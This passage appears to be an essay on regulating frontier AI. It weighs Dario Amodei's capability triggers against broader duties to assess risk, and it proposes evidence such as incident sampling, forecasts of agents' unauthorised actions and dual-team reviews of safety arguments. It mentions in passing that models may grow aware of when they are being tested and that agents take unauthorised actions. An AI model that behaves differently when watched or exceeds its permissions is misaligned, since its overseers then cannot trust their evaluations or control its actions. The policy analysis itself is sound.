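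Amodei therefore keeps a capability trigger for stopping a model, but not for the duty to assess it. That duty would begin when training starts on any frontier model, before anyone could know what the model could do. Models behind the frontier would fall mainly under existing liability law. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should answer for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with the new rules. Such liability resembles the British duty, but it usually begins only after somebody has been hurt, and it is still weak against harms spread thinly over many users.

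Some critics want much more, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

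The blogger behind thezvi supports required risk assessments but doubts that a law could make them hard for an unwilling company to game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework for California's law and another for its own use. Amodei's main remedy is the evaluators inside each company. He said in September that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). According to thezvi, companies have so far given evaluators less access than a full employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

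### Evidence that would change people's minds

Much of the disagreement is about how often models below the thresholds cause severe harm. People who favour capability triggers mostly think such harm is rare, and nothing on the public record proves them wrong. Voluntary incident reports can't be used to estimate the rate, because nobody knows how many deployments they come from. A regulator could instead require a sample of businesses to report both their severe incidents and how widely they use agents.

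Suppose 5,000 businesses let below-threshold agents control important systems, and none reported a severe incident in a year. The true annual rate would then probably be below 3 incidents per 5,000 businesses. This would be good but not conclusive evidence for narrow duties, since 200,000 such businesses could still have up to 120 severe incidents a year. One year without incidents would also be weak evidence about shared faults that appear once a decade. But several severe incidents in the sample should persuade supporters of capability triggers to accept a trigger based on access as well.

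People also differ on whether a developer can argue convincingly about a model's tendencies. If it can't, a duty to do so will produce only paperwork, and regulators would do better to limit capability or access. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Supporters of a wider duty can accept this for the strongest models and still think that the safety argument for a weaker agent rests mostly on what its permissions allow it to do.

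Developers could test their ability to make these arguments. Before each release, a company would publish the rate of unauthorised actions it expected in a particular kind of use, then let outsiders compare the forecast with what monitoring found. If ten forecasts in a row were within a factor of three, a reasonable safety margin would cover the error. If some were wrong by a factor of a hundred, regulators should give such forecasts little weight and look at access instead. An error that large is plausible, since OpenAI found differences of more than a hundredfold when it repeated the July test under product conditions.

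The remaining disagreement is over whether outsiders can review the arguments well enough to find their flaws. A regulator could test this by giving the same safety argument to two teams that do not communicate. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If it finds about half of all flaws, there are roughly 20 in total, and the two teams together have missed about 4. If the teams shared only one flaw, the estimate would rise to 120, and nobody should trust the review. This method underestimates the total when both teams overlook the same difficult flaws, so the regulator should also plant some difficult flaws and count how many the reviewers find.
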